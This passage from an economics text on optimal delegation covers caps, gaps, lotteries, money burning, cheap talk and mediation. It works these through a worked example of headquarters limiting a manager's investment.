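where w_yy and h″ are the second derivatives with respect to the decision. (If there is no smallest value, κ is the greatest lower bound.) If κ is 0.5, for example, the principal's payoff is always at least half as curved as the agent's. By definition, w remains concave after we subtract κ times the agent's payoff. The Lagrangian is therefore concave as long as κF + Λ, the total weight then placed on the agent's payoff, never falls.

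Consider a cap c that binds for types above θ̂, so that c = y_A(θ̂). It is the best of all sets if it satisfies two main conditions:

- **Where the agent is free:** κF(θ) − w_y(θ, y_A(θ)) f(θ) never falls as θ rises from 0 to θ̂.
- **Where the cap binds:** κ(θ − θ̂) ≥ E[w_y(z, c) | z ≥ θ] for every θ from θ̂ up to the highest state, with equality at θ̂.

The principal must also not want a higher decision than the agent does in the lowest state, since otherwise she would want a floor as well.

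With quadratic loss, the two conditions reduce to the earlier requirements that T be convex below the cap and S be nonnegative above it. The first condition rules out gaps below the cap. The equality in the second means that the principal would not gain by moving the cap slightly, and the inequality means that she would not gain by permitting another decision above it.

In the uniform case with constant bias, both second derivatives are −1, so κ = 1. The expression in the first condition is θ + b, which increases with θ. With θ̂ = 1 − 2b and c = 1 − b, the average in the second condition is (1 + θ)/2 − (1 − b), or (θ − θ̂)/2. The left-hand side is θ − θ̂, twice that average, and both are zero at θ̂. The principal also wants less than the agent in the lowest state, so the cap satisfies the conditions.

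### A cost that the manager ignores

The same conditions solve the example of the strained firm. Each state θ is the manager's ideal investment, and all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely. His payoff is θy − y²/2, and headquarters' payoff is θy − y²/2 − y³/6. The curvature ratio is 1 + y, so headquarters is more averse to misses when investments are large. If headquarters could order the manager to sell up to two million euros of existing assets, the lowest feasible decision would be −0.2, and κ would be 0.8.

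At the manager's ideal, headquarters' marginal cost from his last unit of investment is θ²/2. The expression in the first condition is therefore 0.8θ + θ²/2, which rises. For the second, headquarters must want neither more nor less than the cap on average in the states where it binds:

(1 + θ̂)/2 − θ̂ − θ̂²/2 = 0, or θ̂² + θ̂ = 1.

The solution is about 0.618, so the cap is 6.2 million. For higher types, the average in the second condition is again (θ − θ̂)/2, which is less than 0.8(θ − θ̂). No set with gaps can do better than this cap.

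Headquarters' expected payoff is 0.136 with the cap, compared with 0.125 with full discretion and 0.109 with the best fixed budget. If headquarters could observe the market itself, it would get 0.139, only 0.003 more than with the cap.

Amador and Bagwell give a simple rule for problems where the parties differ only because of a cost that depends on the decision and not directly on the state. Suppose the agent always wants more than the principal, the density never falls as the state rises, and the averaging condition gives a cutoff inside the range. Then the cap is the best set if κ is at least 1/2.

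The example explains the 1/2 in the second condition. When states are equally likely, the average of the states above θ rises half as fast as θ. It rises no faster than that if the density is increasing, so a κ of 1/2 is enough. The first condition also requires a κ of at least 1/2 if we allow for the bias falling as fast as possible.

### When the conditions are also necessary

The two conditions are always sufficient, but a cap that fails them may still be best. Amador and Bagwell show that they are also necessary if the density is differentiable and the principal's payoff has the form

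w(θ, y) = A[h(y) + B(θ) + C(θ)y],

where A is a positive constant. In state θ, such a principal ranks decisions exactly as the agent would in state C(θ). The parties may disagree about which decision is best, and by an amount that varies with the state, but they share the same attitude to missing it. Quadratic losses with any pattern of bias belong to this family, which economists call the linear family, although the losses themselves need not be linear.

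Outside the family, the conditions can be too strict because κ is a worst case. Cutting a very small gap near the ideal of type θ hurts the principal if

r(θ) f(θ) − d/dθ [w_y(θ, y_A(θ)) f(θ)]

is positive, where r(θ) is the curvature ratio at that state and decision. The first condition for a cap replaces r(θ) with κ, the smallest ratio anywhere. In the linear family the ratio is the same everywhere, so nothing is lost.

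In the example with the ignored cost, the small-gap test gives 1 + 2θ, while the first condition uses the lower figure of 0.8 + θ. Both are positive, so the difference doesn't matter here. But if headquarters could order the manager to sell up to six million of assets, the ratio would be 0.4 at that extreme. κ would then drop to 0.4, and the cap would fail the second condition even if headquarters never had any use for such a sale.

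### A theorem that covers gaps

Amador and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to sets with gaps and isolated decisions. Their theorem applies to any rule made up of finitely many pooling and separating stretches. As with a cap, we first have to guess the optimal set.

The first step is to fix the order of the stretches and find the best boundaries between them, which is an ordinary calculus problem with a few unknowns. At each jump from a decision y₁ to a higher decision y₂, it produces a multiplier

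λ = f(a) [w(a, y₁) − w(a, y₂)] / (y₂ − y₁),

where a is the boundary type. The agent is indifferent between the two decisions at a, and λ measures how strongly the principal prefers the lower one. If she is indifferent too, λ is zero.

The second step uses these numbers to construct Λ for all types. On separating stretches, Λ equals −w_y f at the agent's ideal. On pooling stretches, κF + Λ is constant, except for a possible jump at the type whose ideal is the pooled decision. The last step is to check that κF + Λ never falls and that each pool satisfies an inequality like the second condition for a cap. If both hold, the guessed set is optimal among all delegation sets. The theorem gives the earlier conditions for an interval as a special case and confirms that Melumad and Shibano's pair of extreme decisions is optimal.

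### A gap in the middle

Amador and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a principal who wants one extreme or the other in most states. In the investment example, suppose headquarters is considering a plant that costs ten million euros and is of little use half-built. Headquarters wants to invest nothing in states below 1/2 − ε and the full ten million in states above 1/2 + ε. Between these thresholds, its ideal investment rises linearly from 0 to 1. The manager wants to invest θ, and all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

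The natural guess is to forbid the middle and permit [0, a] ∪ [1 − a, 1]. The manager then switches sides at state 1/2. In the lower half of the range, a works like a cap that binds in states from a to 1/2, so it should equal headquarters' average ideal in those states. The area under headquarters' ideal there is ε/4, which gives

a(1/2 − a) = ε/4, or a = (1 − √(1 − 4ε))/4.

The equation's other root lies above 1/2 − ε, where the area is less than ε/4, so that root does not solve headquarters' problem. If ε is 1/8, a is about 0.073, so headquarters should permit investments of up to 0.73 million or from 9.27 million to 10 million.

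| Permitted decisions | Principal's loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.2083 |
| every decision from 0 to 1 | 0.0469 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.0208 |
| 0.0625 and 0.9375 | 0.0169 |
| 0 to 0.073, and 0.927 to 1 | 0.0165 |

Most of the benefit comes from forbidding intermediate investments. The two short intervals reduce the loss by only about 2% compared with the best symmetric pair of decisions. They help by letting the manager invest almost nothing in the weakest markets and almost ten million in the strongest.

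The table compares only five sets, but the multipliers rule out all the others. Headquarters is indifferent between the two edges of the gap in state 1/2, so λ is zero there. With κ = 1, the total weight κF + Λ is 2θ up to a, 1/2 from a to 1 − a, and 2θ − 1 above that. It never falls, and it rises only at types who get their ideal decision. The rest of the Lagrangian, apart from terms that the rule cannot affect, is

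∫ [y_P(θ) + 1/2 − 2θ] y(θ) dθ, integrating from a to 1 − a.

Between a and 1/2, the expression in square brackets is positive up to state 1/4 and never positive after it, and its total is zero. A rule that rises over this stretch therefore makes the integral negative, while a constant decision makes it zero. The same is true from 1/2 to 1 − a, where the sign changes at 3/4. The proposed set keeps the decision constant on each side of 1/2, so it maximises the Lagrangian.

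The formula for a applies when ε is below 1/4. Headquarters' ideal then rises more than twice as fast as the manager's in the middle states, the same condition under which two extreme decisions were best in the linear case. Just below ε = 1/4, the best gap runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 million. Above 1/4, full discretion is best, so the gap disappears abruptly. As ε approaches zero, the two intervals shrink to the single decisions 0 and 1.

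Amador and colleagues note that repeating the pattern can produce any number of gaps. For example, if the states run from 0 to 2 and the principal's ideal rises in the same way from 1 to 2 over the second half, the best set is [0, a] ∪ [1 − a, 1 + a] ∪ [2 − a, 2].

### What the theorem adds, and where it stops

The earlier gap test also applies to this example because the losses are quadratic. To go beyond that test, Amador and colleagues multiply the principal's payoff by a weight that depends on the state. The weight is 1 in most states but rises to 2 at the two ends of the range, so the principal loses twice as much from a miss in the weakest or strongest market. This weighting takes her payoff outside the linear family.

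The best set stays the same if the extra weight applies only where the manager gets his ideal and κF + Λ still rises among the types who are free to choose. The edges of the gap depend on the states where he doesn't get it, and the principal's payoff in those states hasn't changed.

This limits how steeply the weight can change. Suppose the weight is K in state 0 and falls linearly to 1 at some state no higher than a. At the end of this stretch, κF + Λ rises at rate 3 − K, so the set remains optimal for K up to 3. If K is larger, headquarters would gain by cutting another small gap near the end of the stretch.

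The theorem is less flexible at a jump. An appendix to the paper shows that the theorem's conditions can hold there only if the curvature ratio in the boundary state equals κ for every decision across the gap. In the example, the boundary state is 1/2, where the weight is at its minimum of 1, so this requirement is met. If headquarters cared most about mistakes in middling markets, the theorem could not confirm the set, even if it was optimal. In the example with the ignored cost, the ratio is 1 + y, which varies across any gap, so the theorem can confirm a cap but not a set with a jump.

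### Delegation as a choice of what to reveal

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk instead translate the delegation problem into the persuasion problem described earlier, in which the principal controls what the agent learns rather than what he may do. It is easiest to see why this works through a third problem that links the two.

Suppose a project has an unknown quality s, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A manager with a hurdle of t gains s − t if he approves it. Headquarters offers him a menu of tests, each of which shows only whether the quality is at least some cutoff y. If he picks a test and approves the project when it passes, his expected gain is

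∫ (s − t) ds = ½[(1 − t)² − (y − t)²], integrating from y to 1.

He therefore picks the cutoff nearest to t, just as an agent with quadratic loss and an ideal decision of t picks the nearest permitted decision, so the menu of cutoffs is a delegation set.

Now suppose headquarters runs every test on the menu and publishes all the results. If the menu has no test between 0.4 and 0.8, a project may pass the test at 0.4 and fail the one at 0.8. The manager then knows only that its quality lies between these numbers and averages 0.6, so he approves it if his hurdle is below 0.6. With the same hurdle, he also approved such projects when he chose his own test, because he picked the cutoff of 0.4. Both arrangements therefore lead to the same approvals, although one restricts his choice of test and the other restricts his information.

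The midpoint of a gap has a meaning in each problem. Under delegation, it is the ideal of the type who is indifferent between the two edges. Under persuasion, it is the average quality of a project known only to lie in the gap. The function T from the gap test also has a simple interpretation. If headquarters wants a manager with hurdle t to approve only projects above y_P(t), its expected payoff when the average quality is m is

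∫ (m − y_P(t)) f(t) dt = T(m), integrating from 0 to m.

In the central-gap example, headquarters would reveal the project's exact quality if it was below 0.073 or above 0.927, and otherwise say only that it was between those values. After the vaguer announcement, managers with hurdles below 1/2 approve the project and the others do not. This suits headquarters well because it wants nearly all managers in the lower group to approve any project and nearly all those in the upper group to reject any project. It reveals the lowest qualities because it wants managers with hurdles just below 1/2 to reject the worst projects.

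The equivalence, in which the decisions of one problem become the states of the other, does not depend on quadratic loss. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove it for any agent whose marginal payoff falls with the decision and rises with the state, and then weaken these assumptions. In the published version (2025), they extend the result to some rules that use lotteries.

The equivalence helps only if the persuasion problem can be solved, and the available tools work best when the principal's payoff depends only on an average. This restricts their use to the linear family, which still includes some losses that are not quadratic. For the earlier agent with h(y) = −y³/3, the average of y² replaces the midpoint. Across a gap from 0.4 to 0.8, this average is about 0.373. Its square root, about 0.611, is the ideal of the type who is indifferent between the edges of the gap.

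Within the linear family, persuasion has an advantage over the Lagrangian method because the curvature of T suggests what to guess. Its conditions for an interval to be optimal are the same as Amador and Bagwell's but require less smoothness. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also gave conditions for a set with one gap between two intervals, six years before the general Lagrangian theorem. That theorem is still useful where the curvature ratio varies, as in the example with extra weight on the extreme markets.

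### Narrowing the search with majorization

Another method uses the fact that a gap spreads decisions out without changing their average, if we count each type equally. In mathematical terms, the rule with the gap majorizes the rule without it. A cap has the same effect if we add imaginary types above the highest real one and permit a very large decision for them to choose.

In *Extreme Points and Majorization* (2021), Andreas Kleiner, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack describe the extreme points of such collections of rules, meaning the rules that are not averages of two others. In the linear family, the principal's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the agent's payoffs. A weighted sum over a convex collection reaches its maximum at an extreme point, so the principal need only compare extreme points. The same description helps solve problems about auctions, contests and persuasion.

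This narrows the possible answers before anyone has to guess. But incentive-compatible rules form a convex collection only if the principal can also use lotteries or impose wasteful costs, which the next section covers. The best extreme point may therefore be a rule that no plain delegation set can produce.

### Several decisions at once

The methods so far deal with one decision and one state. With several decisions, the principal can use a limit on one to restrain the agent's choice on another. Suppose a manager invests in two markets whose states are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In each market he wants to invest four million more than headquarters wants him to. With the best separate caps, six million in each market, headquarters' total loss is about 0.149.

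If headquarters instead fixes the total at ten million and lets the manager divide it, the loss falls to 1/12, or 0.083. He wants the same amount of extra money for each market, so he splits a fixed total exactly as headquarters would. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the size of his bias. Analyzing each market separately would miss this solution.

Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) extends the theory to such problems. As Amador and colleagues explain, he assumes that the principal can use lotteries and that payoffs belong to the linear family. Rules can no longer be described as stairs and separating stretches, because types who differ in two respects have no natural order from low to high. But the agent's payoff is still a convex function of the state, and its slope in each direction gives one of the decisions.

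When there are several decisions, looking for extreme points is less helpful, and a method for verifying a guess is more valuable. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* refers to related work on selling to buyers with several private characteristics, where the extreme points are almost as varied as the full set of mechanisms.

### Agents who can go elsewhere

The standard model also assumes the agent must choose from the principal's set. In practice, he may have alternatives that she cannot remove, and their value to him may depend on the state. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk allow for one decision that the principal cannot forbid, such as shutting down a firm, and Kartik and colleagues study an agent who can always keep the status quo. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (October 2025) allows for a menu of outside options.

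The paper's method bounds the agent's payoff function V. Each type gets at most what his ideal decision would give him and at least what his best outside option would. The paper describes the extreme points of the set of convex functions within these bounds and gives conditions for checking whether a particular one is optimal. The Lagrangian method would require guessing another multiplier for every type who might leave. The newer method avoids this, but it too works only for the linear family.

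One of the paper's results is that better outside options lead to larger delegation sets if the bias is constant and the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Uniform and normal densities are both log-concave.

The investment example shows why. With equally likely states and a bias of 0.2, headquarters caps investment at eight million. Suppose the manager can bypass headquarters and go to the board, which always approves a standard project of 14 million. He does this whenever his ideal investment is above 11 million, because 14 million is then closer to it than eight million. If headquarters keeps its cap, its loss rises from 0.029 to 0.047.

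Headquarters should raise the cap to ten million. Even in the strongest market, where the manager wants 12 million, he then gains nothing by going to the board, and headquarters' loss is 0.035. If the board's standard project costs 12 million instead, any cap below that leaves a gap inside the manager's range. When the bias is constant and states are equally likely, a gap can only do harm, so headquarters should give him full discretion. If the project costs 16 million or more, he has no reason to go to the board, and the cap can stay at eight million.

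## Lotteries and deliberate waste as extra instruments

Headquarters could allow a decision but make it less attractive, rather than simply permit or forbid it. It could attach a lottery, so that a manager who applies for five million euros gets either 2.5 or 7.5 million on a coin toss. Or it could use what economists call money burning, which means imposing a burden that benefits nobody, such as three months of paperwork.

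### What a lottery costs each party

Suppose an option leads to a random decision with mean m and variance q. Under quadratic loss, the expected squared distance from any ideal is the squared distance from the mean plus the variance. The agent therefore loses (m − y_A)² + q and the principal loses (m − y_P)² + q, which is how Jia writes the two payoffs. Only the lottery's mean and variance matter. The variance adds q to each party's loss, and nobody receives that amount.

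With such fines, the principal can make the decision rise smoothly with the state without giving the agent his ideal, which no plain delegation set can do. As before, a small lie must not reduce the agent's loss, which now requires

dq/dθ = 2 (y_A(θ) − m(θ)) · dm/dθ.

If the average decision rises with the state and stays below the agent's ideal, the variance q must rise too. Without lotteries, q is always zero, so the equation reduces to the earlier rule that the agent either gets his ideal decision or gets one that doesn't change with the state.

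In the uniform case, where headquarters wants θ and the manager wants θ + 0.2, headquarters can use lotteries whose mean equals its own ideal in every state if their variance is q = 0.4θ. The variance then rises at the rate 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the earlier charge of 2b per unit of investment. However, headquarters could return a payment, but it cannot recover variance. Its average loss from the lotteries is 0.2, almost seven times its loss under the best cap (0.029) and more than twice its loss with a fixed budget (0.083).

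If the principal draws a cap at random and announces it before the agent chooses, her expected loss is the average of her losses under the separate caps. Jia notes that such a draw can never beat the best single cap when the principal knows the distribution of states, though it can help when she does not. The rest of this section concerns lotteries that the agent must choose before he knows the outcome.

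### Why an interval usually survives

As before, each state θ is labeled by the agent's ideal decision, so his payoff V(θ) is θ²/2 when he gets that decision. Kleiner (2022) shows that a mechanism with lotteries is incentive-compatible exactly when V is convex and never exceeds this first-best payoff. On a graph, each option is a straight line whose slope is its average decision. The line for a certain decision touches the curve θ²/2, and the line for a lottery lies below the curve by at least half the lottery's variance. V is the upper edge of the menu's lines.

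The principal's payoff depends on V as before, with weight T″(θ) on the payoff of type θ. A lottery lowers the payoff of the types who choose it, so it can help the principal only where some of those weights are negative, which is also where gaps help. If T is convex throughout, which means that F + bf never falls, neither lotteries nor gaps help the principal inside the agent's range.

Kovac and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, prove that with quadratic payoffs and a regularity condition on the distribution and the bias, the best mechanism involves no randomness. Amador and Bagwell reach a similar conclusion through money burning, which they note is equivalent to lotteries when both losses are quadratic and equally steep. In that case, their conditions for an interval to be optimal are the same whether or not the principal can burn money.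 So an interval that passes the earlier test against all plain sets is also optimal when menus can include lotteries.

### Where a lottery helps

The case for lotteries is stronger when the best plain set has a gap. Suppose a market is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. The manager wants to invest four million in a weak market, five million in a middling one and six million in a strong one, while headquarters wants to invest nothing, five million and ten million respectively. Headquarters would like to offer five million only in the middling market, but the manager would choose it in all three.

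The best plain set is {0.03, 0.77}, or its mirror image {0.23, 0.97}. Under the first set, the manager invests 7.7 million instead of 5 million in the middling market, and headquarters' expected loss is 0.042.

Headquarters can do better by offering three options, which are 1.33 million, 8.67 million, and a coin toss between about 2.5 and 7.5 million. The coin toss has a mean of five million and a variance of about 0.061. In the weak market, the manager loses (0.4 − 0.133)² = 0.071 if he takes 1.33 million and 0.1² + 0.061 = 0.071 if he takes the coin toss, so he is just willing to take 1.33 million. By symmetry, he is just willing to take 8.67 million in the strong market. In the middling market, he prefers the coin toss to either extreme. Headquarters' expected loss falls to 0.032, about a quarter less than with the best plain set.

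Unlike a gap in the menu, the coin toss keeps a moderate option available for the one market where headquarters wants it, while making that option bad enough that the manager avoids it in the other two.

Lotteries can be far more powerful when losses are not quadratic. Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, an earlier version of their work, give an example in which lotteries can come arbitrarily close to the principal's ideal in every state. This can happen if the principal minds large misses less than the agent does. Suppose the manager who always wants two million more than headquarters still has a quadratic loss, but headquarters' loss is only the distance |y − θ|. The decision is again the change from last year's budget.

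Headquarters promises to carry out the decision θ that the manager reports, except that with a small probability it will miss by K, upwards or downwards with equal chance. In state 0.5, the manager needs to face a variance of 0.2. If K is 100 million euros, a probability of 0.2% is enough, and headquarters' expected miss is 200,000 euros. If K is a billion euros, the probability falls to 0.002% and the expected miss to 20,000 euros. Raising K helps headquarters because, for a given probability, the manager's expected loss from a miss grows with K², while headquarters' grows only with K.

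This is a weak argument for using lotteries in practice, because it assumes that decisions have no practical limit and that a firm would carry out a ruinous one if a random draw selected it.

### An agent who always wants more

Every agent so far has preferred a higher action in some states than in others. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state. Their examples include financial advisers who recommend whatever pays the highest commission, and prosecutors who want a favourable ruling whether or not the defendant is guilty. Given any delegation set, such an agent picks the same option in every state, so his choice reveals nothing about the state.

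A random veto can help. In Hu and Lei's example, a policy maker can keep the status quo or adopt a mild or an aggressive policy. Each new policy is suitable in one of two equally likely states. A suitable policy is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −3, and the status quo 0. Her adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo in either state. Without his information, she does best by keeping the status quo.

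Suppose she commits to approving the mild policy whenever he proposes it and to vetoing the aggressive policy half the time. He then expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so he is willing to propose the suitable one. Her expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4, and Hu and Lei report that no incentive-compatible mechanism gives her more.

They extend the result to a continuum of states and decisions, where the principal has quadratic loss and the agent's payoff equals the decision. Since all types rank options the same way, every option chosen must give the agent the same expected payoff. If an option is a lottery over several new decisions, replacing them with their average leaves the agent's expected payoff unchanged and lowers the principal's expected loss by removing the variance among them. The only randomness worth keeping is therefore the chance of a veto.

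For a closed-form case, let headquarters want to invest θ, with all states between 0 and 1 equally likely, while the manager simply wants as much as possible. A veto leaves him with nothing and costs headquarters 0.1 in every state. If v is the expected investment that every option must give him, a project of size a must survive with probability v/a. Minimising headquarters' loss state by state gives

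a(θ) = √(θ² − 0.1) and veto probability 1 − v/a(θ)

in states above √(v² + 0.1). In lower states, headquarters approves v with certainty. The best value of v is about 0.32.

| State | Proposal, in millions | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.45 | 3.2 | none |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 66% |

Headquarters' expected loss is about 0.039, less than half the 0.083 it would lose with a fixed budget of five million, even though a veto causes a larger loss than the fixed budget does on average. The principal vetoes only above a threshold, and both the proposal and the chance of a veto rise with the state, as Hu and Lei find more generally when the agent dislikes the status quo enough.

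Hu and Lei suggest that this explains why, in many organisations, one body proposes and another can only accept or refuse, as under the closed rule in the US House of Representatives. The explanation relies on strong assumptions about both parties. When the manager proposes 9.5 million, headquarters knows that the market is strong and would like to approve, yet it has to refuse two times out of three. The manager is indifferent among all the proposals, so headquarters has to rely on him to make the right one. No redesign can give him a strict incentive to do so, because his ranking of the options never changes with the state.

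### Paperwork instead of a prohibition

With money burning, the principal offers a menu of pairs, each consisting of a decision and a wasteful cost t. Prohibiting a decision is the extreme case, in which the cost is so high that the agent would never choose it.

Amador and Bagwell assume that the waste lowers the principal's payoff as much as the agent's. They give two reasons, one of which they take from Ambrus and Egorov. An agent who expects to spend months on paperwork will demand a higher salary before he takes the job, so the principal pays for the paperwork. Alternatively, the principal may represent the joint interests of a group that includes the agent, as when governments negotiate a trade agreement that one of them will later apply.

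They find that waste goes unused in many settings. Their conditions for an interval again depend on κ, the smallest ratio of the principal's curvature to the agent's. When waste is available, the only change is that any κ above 1 is treated as 1. So if κ is at most 1, an interval that satisfies the conditions without waste also satisfies them with it. In the earlier example of investment that strained other divisions, κ was 0.8, so headquarters should keep its cap of 6.2 million and require no paperwork.

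The conditions become stricter if the principal's payoff is more curved than the agent's. Take the manager with constant bias b and equally likely states, and let headquarters' loss be A(y − θ)² + t while his is (y − θ − b)² + t. A larger A means that headquarters cares more about getting the investment right, compared with the cost of the waste. Under a cap that binds above θ̂, the condition for types at the cap becomes

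θ − θ̂ ≥ A(θ − θ̂)/2,

which holds only if A is at most 2. Up to that point, the familiar cap of 1 − b is the best of all menus. Beyond it, headquarters should replace the cap with a charge. As long as A is no more than 1/b, the best menu lets the manager invest up to y₀ = 1 − (A − 1)b freely and attaches to any larger investment a wasteful cost of

t = (y − y₀)² / (A − 2).

As A falls towards 2, y₀ approaches 1 − b and the charge above y₀ becomes infinitely steep, so it turns back into a cap. The next table shows the menus for a bias of 0.2.

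| A | Free up to, in millions | Wasteful cost above that | Investment in the strongest market, in millions | Reduction in headquarters' loss compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | prohibitive | 8 | none |
| 3 | 6 | (y − 0.6)² | 9 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | (y − 0.4)²/2 | 9.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | (y − 0.2)²/3 | 9.5 | 20% |

With A = 4, a manager in state 0.8 wants to invest ten million but invests eight, the amount headquarters wants, because each further million brings more paperwork. In state 0.5 he invests six million instead of seven. Unlike a cap of eight million, paperwork restrains him in middling markets and lets him invest more than eight million in the strongest ones. A lottery would be a poor substitute here because headquarters would lose four times as much from its variance as he would, while both lose the same amount from paperwork.

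Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, show that waste of this kind can be part of the best contract. Their leading example is bureaucratic procedures for employees. Waste can remain part of the best contract even if the principal can pay the agent according to his actions, provided those payments have a lower limit. For example, an employer who cannot cut a manager's pay below some minimum may still be able to make him spend time on needless procedures.

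Their explicit solutions, according to Amador and Bagwell, cover quadratic losses and equally likely states. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) uses the Lagrangian method to give sufficient conditions for waste under broader assumptions. For sets with gaps, Amador and colleagues extend their 2025 theorem so it can confirm that a set remains optimal when the principal can also burn money.

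Research on a related contracting problem suggests that waste should be rare. Gonzalez Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, find that waste would let the principal obtain exactly the output she wants and leave the agent no profit from his private information. She should never use it for that purpose, because distorting output reduces her payoff less. Waste becomes more attractive when output has to be chosen too early for such distortions to work. The same logic applies to the delegation example when A is 1. Waste could give headquarters its ideal investment in every market, but headquarters loses far less by using a cap, even though the cap gets almost every investment slightly wrong.

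## If the principal cannot bind herself: advice, full handover and repeated dealings

Every delegation set discussed so far relies on headquarters' promise to accept whatever the manager picks from it. Headquarters may regret that promise once his choice reveals the state.

Inside a firm, courts usually will not enforce a boss's promise to let a subordinate decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a contract cannot transfer decision rights to a subordinate, because the boss can always overturn the subordinate's decisions.

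Headquarters' temptation to overrule the manager depends on the delegation set. Under the best cap for a manager with a constant bias b, headquarters would like to cut investment by b whenever he gets his ideal. It isn't tempted to change his decision when he chooses the cap, because the cap equals headquarters' average ideal in those states. The symmetric pair of extreme decisions for a sluggish manager creates no such temptation, because each decision equals headquarters' average ideal in the states where he takes it. With this pair, headquarters only has to refuse requests for a third option.

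### Advice that binds nobody

If headquarters promises nothing, the manager says whatever he likes about the market, and headquarters then invests what it thinks best. Economists call this cheap talk, because the messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the manager reveals only which of several intervals contains the state of the market.

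Suppose states are equally likely and the manager always wants to invest one million euros more than headquarters does, a bias of 0.1. He can credibly say whether the state is below or above 0.3. Headquarters then invests the average of its ideal amounts over the reported range, which is 1.5 million if the state is below 0.3 and 6.5 million if it is above. In state 0.3 the manager wants four million, halfway between the two, so he is indifferent. In lower states he prefers the smaller amount and in higher states the larger one, so he has no reason to lie. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

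The same indifference condition applies at every boundary when there are more messages, and it makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N messages, the lowest interval has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This is positive only if

b < 1/(2N(N − 1)),

so two messages require a bias below 0.25 and three require one below about 0.083. Headquarters' expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

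The first term is the loss from N intervals of equal length, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the manager's advice conveys no information and headquarters invests five million in every state.

Headquarters can always ignore the advice, and the manager then has no reason to make it informative. The figures for advice assume that the parties use as many messages as possible. Both prefer this on average, because under advice the manager's expected loss is always headquarters' expected loss plus b². With a bias of b = 0.1, the manager loses about 0.041 under advice and only 0.003 under the cap, so he too would be better off if headquarters could bind itself.

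### Handing over the decision

A principal who cannot commit to a cap may still be able to give up control altogether. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that she prefers this to keeping control and taking the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment.

In the uniform case, headquarters loses b² from a handover. With two or more messages, (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term of the loss from advice is at least b² on its own. A handover is therefore better than direct advice whenever the advice conveys any information. It is also better than a fixed budget as long as the bias is below the standard deviation of the state, about 0.29. If the range of possible states were twice as wide, headquarters would hand over the decision to a manager with up to twice this bias.

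The difference between advice and a full handover is greatest, in relative terms, when the parties nearly agree. With a bias of 0.01, the manager can use seven messages, but the highest one covers more than a quarter of all states. Headquarters loses 0.0033 under advice and 0.0001 after a handover, because a manager in control overshoots by only 100,000 euros, while an adviser has to be vague about strong markets to be believed.

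Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Hu and Lei's random veto helped because the principal committed in advance to how often she would use it, a commitment she lacks if she decides after seeing the proposal.

### What a neutral third party can add

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares three ways of involving the manager in the decision. Under negotiation, he and headquarters talk for any finite number of rounds. Under mediation, he reports to a neutral third party, who recommends a decision that headquarters can ignore. Under arbitration, the third party's decision is binding. Arbitration therefore gives headquarters the same options as committing to a delegation set, including the use of lotteries. The best arbitration rule is the familiar cap.

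Headquarters follows a mediator's recommendation y only if y equals the average state in which the mediator makes it. This implies that its expected loss L is 1/3 − E[yθ], and that the manager's is L + b². Incentive compatibility also requires the manager's loss to change with the state at the rate 2(θ + b − m(θ)), where m(θ) is the average decision in state θ. Integrating this and combining the conditions gives

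L = [b(1 − b) + ℓ(0)]/3,

where ℓ(0) is the manager's loss in the weakest market. The best mediator therefore gives the manager his ideal decision in that market, which reduces headquarters' loss to b(1 − b)/3.

With a bias of 0.1, the manager wants one million in the weakest market but gets 1.5 million under direct advice. Removing this error lowers headquarters' loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. One way to do so is for the mediator to recommend:

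- one million in states below 0.04,
- 1.8 million in states from 0.04 to 0.32,
- 6.6 million in higher states.

About once in 126 cases, chosen at random, the mediator ignores the report and recommends one million euros, the lowest recommendation. This noise raises the average state behind that recommendation to exactly 0.1, so headquarters is willing to invest one million. Without the noise, headquarters would infer that the state was below 0.04 and invest only 200,000 euros.

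Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of conversation can replace the mediator if the bias is at most 1/8. With a bias of 0.1, the manager first says whether the state is below 0.2, and if it is, headquarters invests one million. Otherwise the two exchange messages that together work like a random draw neither can control. With probability 4/9, the talk ends and headquarters invests six million. If it continues, the manager says whether the state is above 0.4, and headquarters invests seven million if it is and three million if not. In state 0.2 he would like three million, but the risk of getting six leaves him indifferent between claiming a higher state and accepting one million.

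For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, the best mediator does better than any conversation with a fixed number of rounds. Above 1/2, even binding arbitration cannot use the manager's information.

| Bias | Direct advice, one round | Best mediator | Full handover | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
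| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

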